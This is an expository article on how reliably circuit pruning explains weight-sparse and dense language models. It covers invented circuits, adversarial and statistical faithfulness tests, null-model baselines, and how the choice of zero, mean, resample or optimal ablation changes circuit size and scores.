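It is hard to judge from random networks how much pruning can invent, because their masks had far more freedom than circuit masks do. Zhou and colleagues had a separate switch for each of the 266,000 weights in their digit network. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results on small photographs by keeping between 30% and 70% of the weights, and accuracy was poor when they kept very few. A circuit mask has one switch per node and keeps perhaps a few dozen nodes out of thousands, which leaves far fewer combinations that could work by chance.

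The commenter also argued that if you search through enough scrap metal, you will eventually find a piece that works as a screw, but you can still learn what a real screw is for by looking at it. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects circuits solely because of the experiments on random weights. It doesn't address Drori's own findings, because those come from trained models and compare the circuit directly with the model it came from.

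*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalizes this worry. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, because for many common questions, a record of the network's internal activity fits more than one explanation. The two-name task is a simple example, since both rules fit the pruning prompts.

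### Three nodes that cancel

A network with three nodes is enough to show how deletion can create an ability. Let $t$ and $s$ be two unrelated facts about a prompt, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. One node writes $3t$ to the output, the second writes $s$, and the third writes $-s$. The output is the log-odds of answering $+1$ rather than $-1$:

$$3t + s - s = 3t.$$

The network predicts $t$ well, with a loss of 0.05. It can't predict $s$, because the two $s$ terms cancel. If we score its answers against $s$, it is right half the time. It is just as confident when it's wrong, so its loss is 1.55, much worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both answers equal probability.

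We now prune the network for the task of predicting $s$, keeping the node that writes $s$ and ablating the other two. Each node's average is zero, so mean ablation and zero ablation are equivalent here. The output is now $s$, and the circuit gives the right answer on every prompt. Its loss is 0.31 because the output is small, but Gao and colleagues allow rescaling after pruning, and tripling the output lowers the loss to 0.05. Pruning has therefore produced a one-node circuit for a task that the full network cannot do.

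The removal test doesn't rule out this circuit either. Without the circuit, the network outputs $3t - s$, and the loss on $s$ is 2.07, well above any reasonable threshold for failure. The circuit therefore counts as both sufficient and necessary. Neither criterion uses $L(M)$, the loss of the intact network, which was already 1.55. A researcher can rule out this case, as well as Drori's nonsense circuit, by first checking that the intact model can do the task.

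But the check doesn't help if $s$ and $t$ are linked in the pruning prompts. Suppose the task is to report the gender of the first name. Let $t$ be that gender and $s$ the gender of the second name, with $+1$ for female and $-1$ for male. If the two names in every prompt have opposite genders, then $s = -t$, so the node that writes $-s$ always gives the right answer, as does the node that writes $3t$. After rescaling, the two one-node circuits have the same size and the same loss, so the search can return either.

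| | Intact network ($3t$) | Circuit that writes $-s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite-gender prompts | always right | always right |
| Same-gender prompts | always right | always wrong |

This is a cleaner form of the pattern in Drori's 77 runs. The intact network can do the task, and the circuit scores perfectly on the prompts used for pruning, but the network never relies on the circuit's rule.

The example also shows how pruning can change a node's meaning. If a fourth node reads the sum of the two $s$ terms, that sum is always zero in the intact network. Once pruning deletes the node that writes $-s$, the fourth node tracks $s$ exactly, even though its incoming weights haven't changed. Someone who looks only at the pruned network will label it a detector for $s$.

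In a trained network, cancellation would be messier, with many nodes partially offsetting one another. Drori doesn't trace which deleted nodes had been cancelling which, so cancellation is a possible but unproven cause of his findings. He also found signs of a second cause in how the model rescales its activations when most nodes are off.

### How far the findings reach

Drori calls it "somewhat reassuring" that the nonsense circuit is larger than the real one. If pruning could invent a circuit for any task as easily as it finds a real one, the nonsense task would have needed no more nodes than the real task, but it needed three times as many. Still, a threefold difference is not a large margin. A network with only 1,000 nodes has about $10^{23}$ sets of 10 nodes and about $10^{57}$ sets of 30, so a search for larger circuits has far more candidates that might work by accident. A 10-node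 circuit is therefore better evidence than a 30-node circuit from the same model. Drori reports only one nonsense task, so we can't tell whether others would need larger or smaller circuits.

Drori's use of zero ablation is a more serious limitation, because Gao and colleagues froze deleted nodes at their averages. He writes in hindsight that mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had around 100 nodes. He didn't repeat the four comparisons with mean ablation. The three-node example works with either method, so switching to mean ablation can't rule out invented circuits in principle, but it might make them rarer.

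The models were also much smaller than frontier models, with two layers for those trained on simple stories and eight for most of the OpenAI models. But the problem seems unlikely to disappear with size, since a larger network gives the search more nodes to choose from. When Ramanujan and colleagues widened their random networks while keeping the same number of weights, they found better masks. Nobody knows whether the same holds for node masks in trained models, but the burden of proof seems to fall on those who think larger models are less prone to the problem.

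A smaller caveat is that the 100 runs all used the same pruning settings, which Drori tuned once for each model and task. He points out that the tuning may have found lucky settings for one model and unlucky ones for another, so different settings might have produced more or fewer bad circuits. The runs show that pruning can repeatedly return a circuit with the wrong rule, but the share that did so is not a reliable estimate of how often it happens in general.

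Drori states that his results concern the pruning algorithm and provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* gives some support for separating the two, because it tested Drori's own models without pruning them for a task. As the previous section reported, many more weights had a reliable description in his sparse model than in his dense one. In the sparse models, reliable descriptions were most common among weights with a large effect on the loss, about a quarter of which had one. For example, one weight in Drori's sparse model mattered mainly around words for speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

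That study removed only one weight at a time, so it couldn't have found a combination of deletions whose effects happen to cancel. The sparse model can therefore have clearer parts than the dense model even if pruning combines those parts into the wrong circuit.

Drori expects *attribution graphs*, which map how a model's learned features influence a particular output, to be more faithful than pruned circuits because researchers don't trim them by directly optimizing the loss. He says someone should check this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, examined a tool used to build such graphs, the cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to stand in for a model's MLP blocks. In a toy model whose true mechanism was known, the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. The outputs matched, but the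 intermediate steps were gone. So a circuit can be unfaithful even if no one searched for a mask, although a toy model doesn't show how common this is in practice.

Among the OpenAI circuits, Drori's findings matter most for those that nobody has compared with the intact model. Gao and colleagues made such comparisons, including the long-list test for brackets, only among the circuits they interpreted by hand. Those circuits cover three of the 20 tasks, but the 16-fold size advantage is an average over all 20. A circuit for one of the other tasks could be small and accurate and still follow a rule that the model doesn't use.

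## The case for adversarial and statistical tests

Drori exposed his misleading circuits by examining them one at a time and thinking of prompts on which they might fail. Other researchers want tests that don't depend on someone guessing where a circuit will fail. Like him, they worry that a search can find something that scores well on almost any measure it optimizes, so they trust a circuit only if it passes a test that the search could not optimize for. Some of these tests interfere with the nodes outside the circuit, and others repeat the search where there is no real circuit to find.

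### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces a node's activation with the same node's activation on a different input and checks whether performance holds up. It should hold up when nodes outside the circuit are given any values they take on the pretraining data, and when activations with the same supposed meaning are swapped. For example, one neuron in the string-closing circuit is supposed to be positive whenever the string opened with a double quotation mark, so its value on one double-quoted string should work equally well on any other.

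The demand about nodes outside the circuit would rule out the false circuit in the previous section's three-node network. The network's nodes write $3t$, $s$ and $-s$ to the output, and the false circuit keeps only the node that writes $-s$. This node gives the right answer, $t$, on every pruning prompt, because the two names always have opposite genders and so $s=-t$. With its output tripled, the false circuit has a loss of 0.05, the same as the true circuit, which keeps only the node that writes $3t$.

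Another test gives each deleted node the value it had on some other pruning prompt, chosen at random. The true circuit's loss rises to 0.10, still below the usual target of 0.15. The false circuit's loss rises to 3.0, because random values from the deleted $3t$ node overwhelm its signal. The test therefore distinguishes the two circuits even without a same-gender prompt.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their weight-sparse circuits don't fully meet either demand, but they give figures only for interchangeability. Those figures come from the binarization experiment described earlier, which replaces each activation in a circuit with whichever of two values, $\ell$ or $r$, is closer. If a node's activation means only "on" or "off", and its exact size doesn't matter, this should do little harm.

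To choose starting values, they tried cutoffs a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between each node's lowest and highest activation. For each cutoff, they set $\ell$ and $r$ to the average activations below and above it, then kept the option that hurt performance least. They then trained the circuit while gradually changing each node's response from the identity function, which leaves activations unchanged, to a step function that outputs only $\ell$ or $r$. All the circuits started from the same task loss, so any increase came from binarization.

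The mixed results depended partly on model size. Circuits from models with more total weights, but the same number of nonzero ones, were generally easier to binarize. Some failures to binarize are harmless. Two values can't represent the three-level depth node in the bracket circuit, or certain attention keys that grow steadily through the text so that the model attends more to recent tokens.

Binarization is also easier to pass than the requirement it stands in for, which is that any two activations on the same side of the cutoff be interchangeable. The procedure picks $\ell$ and $r$ to preserve performance, so a pass shows only that some two-valued version of the circuit works. Fixing the cutoff and randomly swapping activations on the same side of it would be closer to what Chan and colleagues intended.

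The main objection to causal scrubbing is that it may reject explanations that are useful but incomplete. Drori thinks the idea is on the right track but "possibly too strict". For his own measure, he took the 20 nodes in a model that raise the task loss most when ablated and calculated what share of them appear in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes had dense activations with no clear meaning, and he suspects they only keep the network's activations in their normal range. If so, a circuit could leave them out and still describe how the model reaches its answer, but a strict test would reject it.

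### An adversary that restores deleted nodes

A commenter on Drori's post, who works on a method called parameter decomposition, suggested a different remedy. Ordinary pruning deletes all the nodes outside the circuit at once, so the search can choose deletions that happen to cancel. The commenter proposed letting an *adversary*, a second optimization procedure, switch some of the deleted nodes back on. The search selects the circuit $C$, and the adversary then selects the set $R$ of restored nodes that raises the loss most:

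$$\min_{C}\left[\max_{R \subseteq M \setminus C} L(C \cup R) + \lambda\,|C|\right].$$

Here $M$ is the set of all nodes, $|C|$ is the number of nodes in the circuit, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per node, as before. Ordinary pruning is the case in which $R$ is always empty. If the adversary restores every node, the loss is $L(M)$, the intact network's loss. A circuit can therefore pass only if the intact network also performs the task, which rules out the circuit for Drori's nonsense task.

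The three-node network shows what happens when the intact model does perform the task. These are the losses on the opposite-gender prompts used for pruning:

| Nodes restored | True circuit ($3t$) | False circuit ($-s$, output tripled) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The node that writes $s$ | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| The other circuit's node | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| All deleted nodes | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Restoring the node that writes $s$ cancels the false circuit's output, so the circuit performs at chance. Restoring the same node only reduces the true circuit's output from $3t$ to $2t$. Restoring all the deleted nodes does not expose the false circuit, because that also brings back the $3t$ node. The adversary therefore has to find the particular combination of deleted nodes that breaks the false circuit when restored.

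A circuit that passes also combines well with other circuits. Suppose that $C_1$ survives every possible restoration on one task, and that $C_2$ is a circuit for another. Adding $C_2$ to $C_1$ can't ruin the first task, since the adversary could already have restored those nodes:

$$L_1(C_1 \cup C_2) \le \max_{R \subseteq M \setminus C_1} L_1(C_1 \cup R).$$

Ordinary sufficiency gives no such guarantee. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) consider this property essential for combining explanations of single behaviors into an account of the whole model. In their extreme example, someone invents a separate component for every input and fits it to reproduce the model's output on that input. Each explanation would score perfectly on its own, but together they would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model works.

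Circuits that must pass an adversarial test are larger. If two nodes add large and opposite amounts to the output, ordinary pruning can delete both, but an adversary can restore just one and make the answer wrong. The search then has to keep both nodes, even though together they contribute nothing. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the circuit is for. The pair isn't needed to show which information produces the answer, but someone who plans to edit the network needs to know about it.

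### Keeping the adversary from exploiting noise

An adversary with no restrictions can break true circuits too. Suppose that a circuit writes $3t$, where $t$ is $1$ or $-1$ depending on the correct answer, and that 1,000 deleted nodes each add or subtract 0.02 at random, regardless of the task. On any single prompt, about 500 of them push toward the wrong answer. If an adversary restores only those nodes, together they add about 10 in the wrong direction. The output becomes about $-7t$, and the model is confidently wrong even though the restored nodes have no organized role in the computation.

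The commenter's solution is to make the adversary choose one set $R$ for an entire batch of prompts. A node that pushes the wrong way on one prompt pushes the right way on another, so restoring any fixed set mostly averages out. Even restoring all 1,000 nodes would typically shift the output by only about 0.6. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on prompt $i$ of $N$, then

$$\max_{R}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(C\cup R)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{R_i}\ell_i(C\cup R_i).$$

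The left side is for the batch-wide adversary and the right side is for the unrestricted one. The gap between them shrinks with the batch size and is zero for a single prompt, so the restriction is only useful with many varied prompts. It doesn't protect the false circuit in the table, because restoring the same node breaks that circuit on every prompt.

### What adversarial pruning has found

The published results come from parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into many simple *subcomponents*. Each subcomponent reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction in the output. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale $g$ from 0 to 1. A test then runs the model with every subcomponent at strength

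$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

An essential subcomponent ($g=1$) always runs at full strength, but an unimportant one ($g=0$) can take any strength from zero to full, set by $r$. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses *stochastic ablation*, in which the values of $r$ are random and training minimizes the average difference between the outputs of the altered and original models. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the random draws but added an adversary that adjusts $r$ by gradient ascent to maximize the difference.

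They applied the method to a dense four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. They then pruned the subcomponents further for single predictions. This is close to circuit pruning, except that the units are subcomponents and each graph explains one prompt.

For the prompt "The princess lost her crown", they looked for the subcomponents that predict "her" after "lost". The intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned once without an adversary or random draws, and once with both:

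| | Pruned without an adversary | Pruned with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" when run alone | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| With deleted parts randomly restored | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| With deleted parts adversarially restored | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Adversarial ablation reduces the small graph's probability of "her" to almost nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the graph's six subcomponents can produce "her" but can't suppress the pathways that favor other words. The graph otherwise looks like a good explanation. One of its two pathways carries the femaleness of "princess" forward, the other detects a verb that often precedes a pronoun, and the graph still works when "lady" replaces "princess". Random restoration raises its score, so a researcher who used only stochastic ablation would have become more confident in it.

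They expect the same problem wherever researchers prune without an adversary, including in Gao and colleagues' circuits. This concern is reasonable, but the princess example supports a narrower claim. The six subcomponents correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two main pathways in the larger graph, so the small graph seems to be a real part of the mechanism with much of the rest missing. Drori's worst circuits, by contrast, followed the wrong rule.

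The difference in size also comes partly from the size penalty, which Bushnaq and colleagues set at 1.0 for the small graph and 0.09 for the large one. A search with a penalty eleven times as high per subcomponent will keep fewer of them, with or without an adversary. Matching the penalties, or comparing graphs at equal loss, would show how many of the extra 144 subcomponents are due to the adversary.

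The larger graph also has problems. When run alone, it gives "her" a probability of 1.000, far above the intact model's 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues treat such overperformance as a sign of unfaithfulness in graphs pruned without an adversary. They acknowledge that the 150 subcomponents omit some of the relevant computation. A matching graph for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 subcomponents, 95 of them shared with the first, and its probability fell from 1.000 to 0.383 under the adversary.

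How much robustness to demand is unclear. Across ordinary text, they measured how far the decomposed model's predictions drifted from the original's as the adversary took more optimization steps. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

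At 320 steps, the predictions have almost nothing in common with the original model's. Some of this difference may come from the adversary exploiting noise, even though it had to use the same choices across the batch. Bushnaq and colleagues think their decomposition should withstand more attacks than it does, though they don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every possible one. For now, they suggest that an explanation should survive any ablation someone might realistically perform when studying or editing the model.

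These numbers also complicate the idea of a test that the search can't be tuned to pass. Training against an adversary favors circuits that resist that adversary, but not necessarily others. A circuit pruned this way should therefore be tested afterwards against a different or stronger adversary. Passing would still show only that this adversary found no damaging set, since 1,000 deleted nodes have $2^{1000}$ subsets and gradient ascent tries very few of them.

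*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of batch-wide adversary to decompose a network for a chosen set of data, so the approach is spreading within parameter decomposition. But nobody seems to have published an adversarial test of circuits from a weight-sparse model. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, because OpenAI has released its sparse models and their pruned circuits.

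### Equivalence and independence

Statistical tests check whether a circuit's behavior differs from what we would expect if a given hypothesis about it were true. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed several such tests, including one for minimality, and applied them to six known circuits. These circuits were made of attention heads and MLP layers rather than single neurons. Researchers had written two into a model by hand and discovered the other four in trained transformers.

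Their equivalence test compares the circuit with the intact model prompt by prompt. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's on a random prompt, the hypothesis is that each is about equally likely to win:

$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance chosen in advance. A circuit fails if it usually does worse than the model, but also if it usually does better. This makes the test a useful complement to circuit pruning, which rewards a low loss without asking whether the model's own loss is equally low. The princess graphs, for instance, overshoot the model on their one prompt, and a circuit that did so on most prompts would fail.

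The independence test looks at what remains once the circuit is gone. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the damaged model's scores should be unrelated to the intact model's:

$$s(\bar{C}(X);Y) \perp s(M(X);Y),$$

where $s$ is the score, $\bar{C}$ is the model without the circuit, and $X$ and $Y$ are a random prompt and its answer. To test this, Shi and colleagues measure how strongly the two sets of scores depend on each other, then repeatedly shuffle the pairing to see how much dependence arises by chance. This can detect leftovers that the removal test misses. The damaged model might fail on every prompt but fail less badly on those that the intact model finds easy, which suggests that some relevant information survived.

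Both hand-written circuits passed both tests. The four discovered circuits, which are among the best known, all failed equivalence, and only the *induction* circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, passed independence. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for choosing names in GPT-2 small failed both tests. The hand-written circuits' results show that a real circuit can pass both tests, at least in a model built to contain it.

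But a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the null hypothesis in both tests is that the circuit is good. Suppose that a circuit beats the model on 65% of prompts and that $\epsilon$ is 0.1, so a true rate between 40% and 60% is acceptable. With 100 prompts, a result at least this high would occur about 18% of the time even if the true rate were 60%, so the circuit passes. With 1,000 prompts, it would occur less than 0.1% of the time, so the circuit fails. A researcher could therefore get a bad circuit to pass by testing it on few prompts.

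The intact and damaged models' scores can also be dependent even if nothing of the circuit's mechanism remains. If some prompts contain rare words, for example, both models may do worse on them for reasons unrelated to the task, and their scores will then be correlated.

Shi and colleagues therefore added more flexible tests, including one for whether a circuit matches the model's behavior better than most randomly drawn circuits do. The null hypothesis is that it does not. They report that even the discovered circuits are far from random subnetworks. Such a result is reassuring for a circuit that someone proposed from theory, but it proves little for a pruned circuit, because any competent search will beat random draws. The fair comparison for a pruned circuit is with what the same search finds when there is no real circuit to find.

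### Rerunning the search on a null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons of this kind for interpretability methods in general. Its demonstration used 300 sentences from film reviews and a language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative better than chance, even though the model had learned nothing about sentiment. Accuracy on a model with random weights is therefore a better baseline than chance.

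For circuit pruning, the procedure would be to make $B$ randomized copies of the network, run the whole search on each, and record how many nodes it needs to reach the target loss. If the circuit from the trained model has $k$ nodes and the circuit from copy $b$ has $k_b$, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : k_b \le k\}}{B + 1}.$$

This is the standard $p$-value for a test based on random copies. A search that never reaches the target counts as needing more than $k$ nodes. If the trained model's circuit has 12 nodes and 19 randomized copies need between 25 and 60, then $p = 1/20 = 0.05$. If one copy had needed only 11 nodes, $p$ would be $2/20 = 0.10$. The copies should have as many nonzero weights as the original, since sparsity itself affects circuit size.

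The search on each copy has to repeat every step that produced the original circuit, so the test takes a lot of computing time. Gao and colleagues use 256 pruning runs to tune and find one circuit, so 19 copies would take 4,864 more. Testing 20 tasks adds to this, because if all 20 circuits were false, about one would still be expected to pass at a cutoff of 0.05. The simplest correction is to divide the cutoff by 20, which gives 0.0025 and requires at least 399 copies, or about 102,000 pruning runs per task. Researchers could save computing time by tuning less on the copies, as long as they also tuned less on the real network.

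A more basic objection is that random weights may be too easy to beat. A trained language model represents the gender of names, while a random one has not been trained to do so in a convenient form. Almost any circuit that uses this information will therefore be smaller than the random model's, whether or not the trained model uses the information in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting such artifacts "a low bar". It lists alternatives, including randomizing only one block of the network and using a checkpoint from partway through training. These keep more of the learned structure, so beating them is more informative.

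For pruned circuits, it may be better to keep the model's weights unchanged and change the task. Shuffling the answers separately for each prompt would be too lenient a test, because no general rule would fit them and pruning could fit them only by memorizing. A harder comparison keeps a consistent rule but makes the answers arbitrary, as in Drori's nonsense task. All the model's knowledge of gender is still available, so the test measures how easily pruning can connect that knowledge to words the model would never predict.

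Drori's result is one draw from this null distribution. The nonsense circuit was larger than the real one, but with $B=1$ the lowest possible $p$-value is 0.5. Running the search with 19 different pairs of arbitrary words would lower that minimum to 0.05, and his two-layer models are small enough for this to be practical.

Even a demanding null can't show which of two circuits the model uses. In Drori's two-name task, the false circuit chooses the opposite of the second name's gender. It predicts sensible words, uses information the model has, and could easily be smaller than any nonsense circuit. More random copies won't resolve this ambiguity, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls *non-identifiability*. When several mechanisms could each produce the behavior, the paper suggests intervening on the network in more targeted ways. For a pruned circuit, that means changing what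 the deleted nodes do.

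## What value should replace a deleted node

When a search deletes a node, later nodes still take an input from it, so the researcher has to supply a value. The choice of value may have changed the size of a circuit about tenfold in Drori's models. It also affects which parts of a computation count as the task.

### Four replacement values

Let $x_i(p)$ be the activation of node $i$ on prompt $p$, and let $\tilde{x}_i$ be its replacement. Zero ablation sets

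$$\tilde{x}_i = 0.$$

Mean ablation uses the node's average over some reference set of prompts $p'$:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathbb{E}_{p'}\left[x_i(p')\right].$$

Resample ablation draws one prompt $p'$ at random from the reference set, regardless of $p$, and uses the node's value there:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i(p').$$

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a fourth option, which is to use whichever constant does the least damage:

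$$\tilde{x}_i = a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_p\left[D\big(M_{i \to a}(p),\, M(p)\big)\right].$$

Here $M(p)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_{i \to a}(p)$ is its prediction with the node fixed at $a$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. No formula gives $a^*$, so the search for it starts from the mean and proceeds by gradient descent.

Suppose that a node has the value 4 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half. It feeds a unit that computes $\max(0, x-3)$, so the unit normally outputs 1 or 3. If $D$ is the squared difference from the unit's normal output, the four methods compare as follows:

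| Ablation | Value sent | Unit's output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 6 | 1 or 3 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Resample | 4 or 6, at random | 1 or 3, at random | 2 |
| Optimal | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a node sends a unit a constant 5, which keeps the unit above its threshold, and a signal of plus or minus 1. The signal is irrelevant to the task, but a later step works only if the unit's output is around 2. Zero ablation removes both the constant and the signal, so the search has to keep the node just for its constant. If the search uses mean ablation instead, it can delete the node, and the constant still reaches the unit without counting toward the circuit's size. A small circuit found with mean ablation may therefore depend on many constants that nobody has listed.

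Resampling keeps a node's value in its usual range but adds noise. If 100 such nodes feed one output and we resample each separately, their sum varies randomly by about 10, whereas mean ablation adds no variation.

The optimal constant equals the mean here only because the unit's response is a straight line between 4 and 6. If the node's values were 0 and 6 instead, the unit would normally output 0 or 3. Replacing the node with its mean, 3, would give an output of 0 and an average squared error of 4.5, the same error as zero ablation or resampling. The optimal constant, 4.5, would give an output of 1.5 and an error of 2.25.

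Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage than the optimal constant. Let $g(a)$ be the average damage when the node is fixed at $a$. A random replacement $A$ that doesn't depend on the prompt is a mixture of constants, so its average damage is

$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ge \min_a g(a) = g(a^*).$$

They attribute the damage from ablation to two causes. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm from inserting a misleading value, which can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Any damage beyond $g(a^*)$ must be spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacements. In the 4-or-6 example, zero ablation's error of 5 therefore includes at least 4 from spoofing, and resampling's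 error of 2 includes at least 1.

### Which data the average covers

"Mean ablation" can refer to different methods, because the mean depends on the reference set. Gao and colleagues average each node over the pretraining data and use that one number at every token. Li and Janson average over the task's own prompts. Wang and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small picks a name, average separately at each token position over versions of their prompts with unrelated names.

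Suppose a node is 1 inside a string and 0 elsewhere, and a tenth of all pretraining tokens are inside strings. Its pretraining mean is 0.1. In the string-closing task, the last token is always inside a string, so the task mean at that position is 1. If we delete the node and substitute 1, the rest of the model still receives the information that a string is open. If we substitute 0.1, that information is gone, and a circuit that needs it has to include the node. Substituting a mean removes only the information that varies across the tokens averaged, so averaging over a narrower set lets the circuit use more information without including the nodes that carry it.

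This may also explain why Drori found that some nodes left out of his circuits were important under both zero and mean ablation. He suspects that these nodes act much like constants, but replacing a true constant with its mean would do no harm. The nodes may be nearly constant on the task's prompts, but at a level different from their pretraining average.

### What paired prompts leave in place

Activation patching takes the narrowing furthest, because its reference set is a single partner prompt that differs from the original in one detail:

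$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i(\pi(p)),$$

where $\pi(p)$ is the partner of $p$. Li and Janson call this *counterfactual ablation*, and they classify it as partial because the replacement still depends on the prompt.

Gao and colleagues rejected patching because it misses whatever the two prompts share, such as the variable name in the `set_or_string` task. If one prompt begins with `items = set()` and the other with `items = ""`, a node that carries the name `items` has the same value on both. Then $x_i(\pi(p)) = x_i(p)$, so patching doesn't change the node. The resulting circuit may show how the model distinguishes a set from a string, but not how it determines which variable to look up.

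Replacing a deleted node's value with values from other prompts in the task removes the variable name only if those prompts use different names. The type-tracking circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand comes from a version of the task in which the variable is always called `current`, so even a task average taken at each position would leave the name in place. The average over pretraining data removes it, which is presumably why their circuit includes a step that copies the name.

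However, patching limits spoofing, because the partner prompt is so similar that the replacement values fit with the rest of the network's activations. Li and Janson consider it possibly the best of the earlier measures of a component's importance where suitable partners exist. They also note that someone has to design partners for each task, which may be impossible for some tasks. Leaving the name intact helps if a researcher only wants to know where the model stores a variable's type, but it is a mistake to present the resulting circuit as everything the model needs for the task.

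### Zero or mean

Both sides of the dispute over zero and mean ablation rely on circuit size. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori pruned with each method and found that zero ablation gave smaller circuits at a given loss in all but one of his plots, usually by a wide margin. A commenter on the post was surprised and wrote that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite", but gave no figures or description of the models. The commenter may be a member of the OpenAI team, given the words "our experiments", but the comment does not confirm this.

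The choice of replacement can greatly change the size of the circuit. Drori needed around 10 nodes for the pronoun task with zero ablation, and he puts the figure for mean ablation at around 100. This tenfold ratio is rough because he doesn't give the exact loss for the larger circuit. Still, it is not far from the 16-fold advantage that Gao and colleagues report for sparse models over dense ones, though they count edges rather than nodes. If someone compared a sparse model pruned with zero ablation to a dense model pruned with mean ablation, the choice of replacement could account for much of the difference in circuit size.

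The 4-or-6 example suggests that zero ablation should give larger circuits, since the search has to keep nodes to supply their constants. Drori's pronoun circuit has several such nodes in the second MLP block. They receive no input from other nodes in the circuit, so they output the same value on every prompt. Mean ablation might have supplied some of these constants even with the nodes deleted.

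Some other effect must therefore outweigh this one in his models. One candidate is that constants can also hold a pathway shut. Let $x$ be the same 4-or-6 node, and let $y$ be a node that carries the answer as 2 or 4. A unit computes

$$\max(0,\, y - x).$$

In the intact network, $y$ is never larger than $x$, so the unit always outputs 0. It still outputs 0 if we replace $x$ with its mean of 5 or with a resampled value. But if we replace $x$ with zero, the unit outputs 2 or 4, which reveals the answer. Zero ablation has created a pathway that the intact model never uses. A search that can create such pathways will often find a shorter route to the answer, and the resulting circuit will be smaller but less faithful.

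The dominant effect presumably depends on the model and the task. Mean ablation gives smaller circuits if the deleted nodes' constants mostly support the computation, while zero ablation does if they mostly interfere with it. Drori's models and OpenAI's differ in depth and training text, so a different effect could dominate in each, and Drori and the commenter could both be right.

Zero ablation is easier to defend in weight-sparse models than in most others. The common objection is that zero is an arbitrary value, which a node may never have in normal use. But at each node location, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest quarter or so of the activations and set the rest to exactly zero. They also chose a normalization that preserves the special meaning of zero in the residual stream. If a node is 8 on a quarter of tokens and 0 on the rest, mean ablation sets it to 2, a value it never has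 normally. When thousands of nodes are deleted, mean ablation can add thousands of small constants that never appear together on a real input.

Still, Drori's later preference for mean ablation seems reasonable, because he had chosen zero ablation to get smaller circuits and came to regard that goal as misleading. But he didn't test the preference, and the blocked pathway doesn't show that mean ablation is better, because mean ablation can also open a pathway if the node that normally blocks it has a low average activation but rises whenever the pathway would otherwise matter.

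### How far scores move

Dense models show the same sensitivity. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested known circuits in dense models while changing one detail of the method at a time. They list six choices that define an ablation: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to remove or restore information, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

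Their main case was the name-choosing circuit of Wang and colleagues, which originally recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating at every token position also gave lower scores than following the positions specified in the circuit. Averaging over more prompts steadily raised the score. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

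Switching from ablating nodes to ablating edges raised the score substantially. Ablating a node changes what every later node receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified positions, the method that best matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%.

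The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose the model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and by 2. The average gap is 2.5 for both, so the circuit recovers 100%. If we instead calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. They also found large differences between prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many individual prompts.

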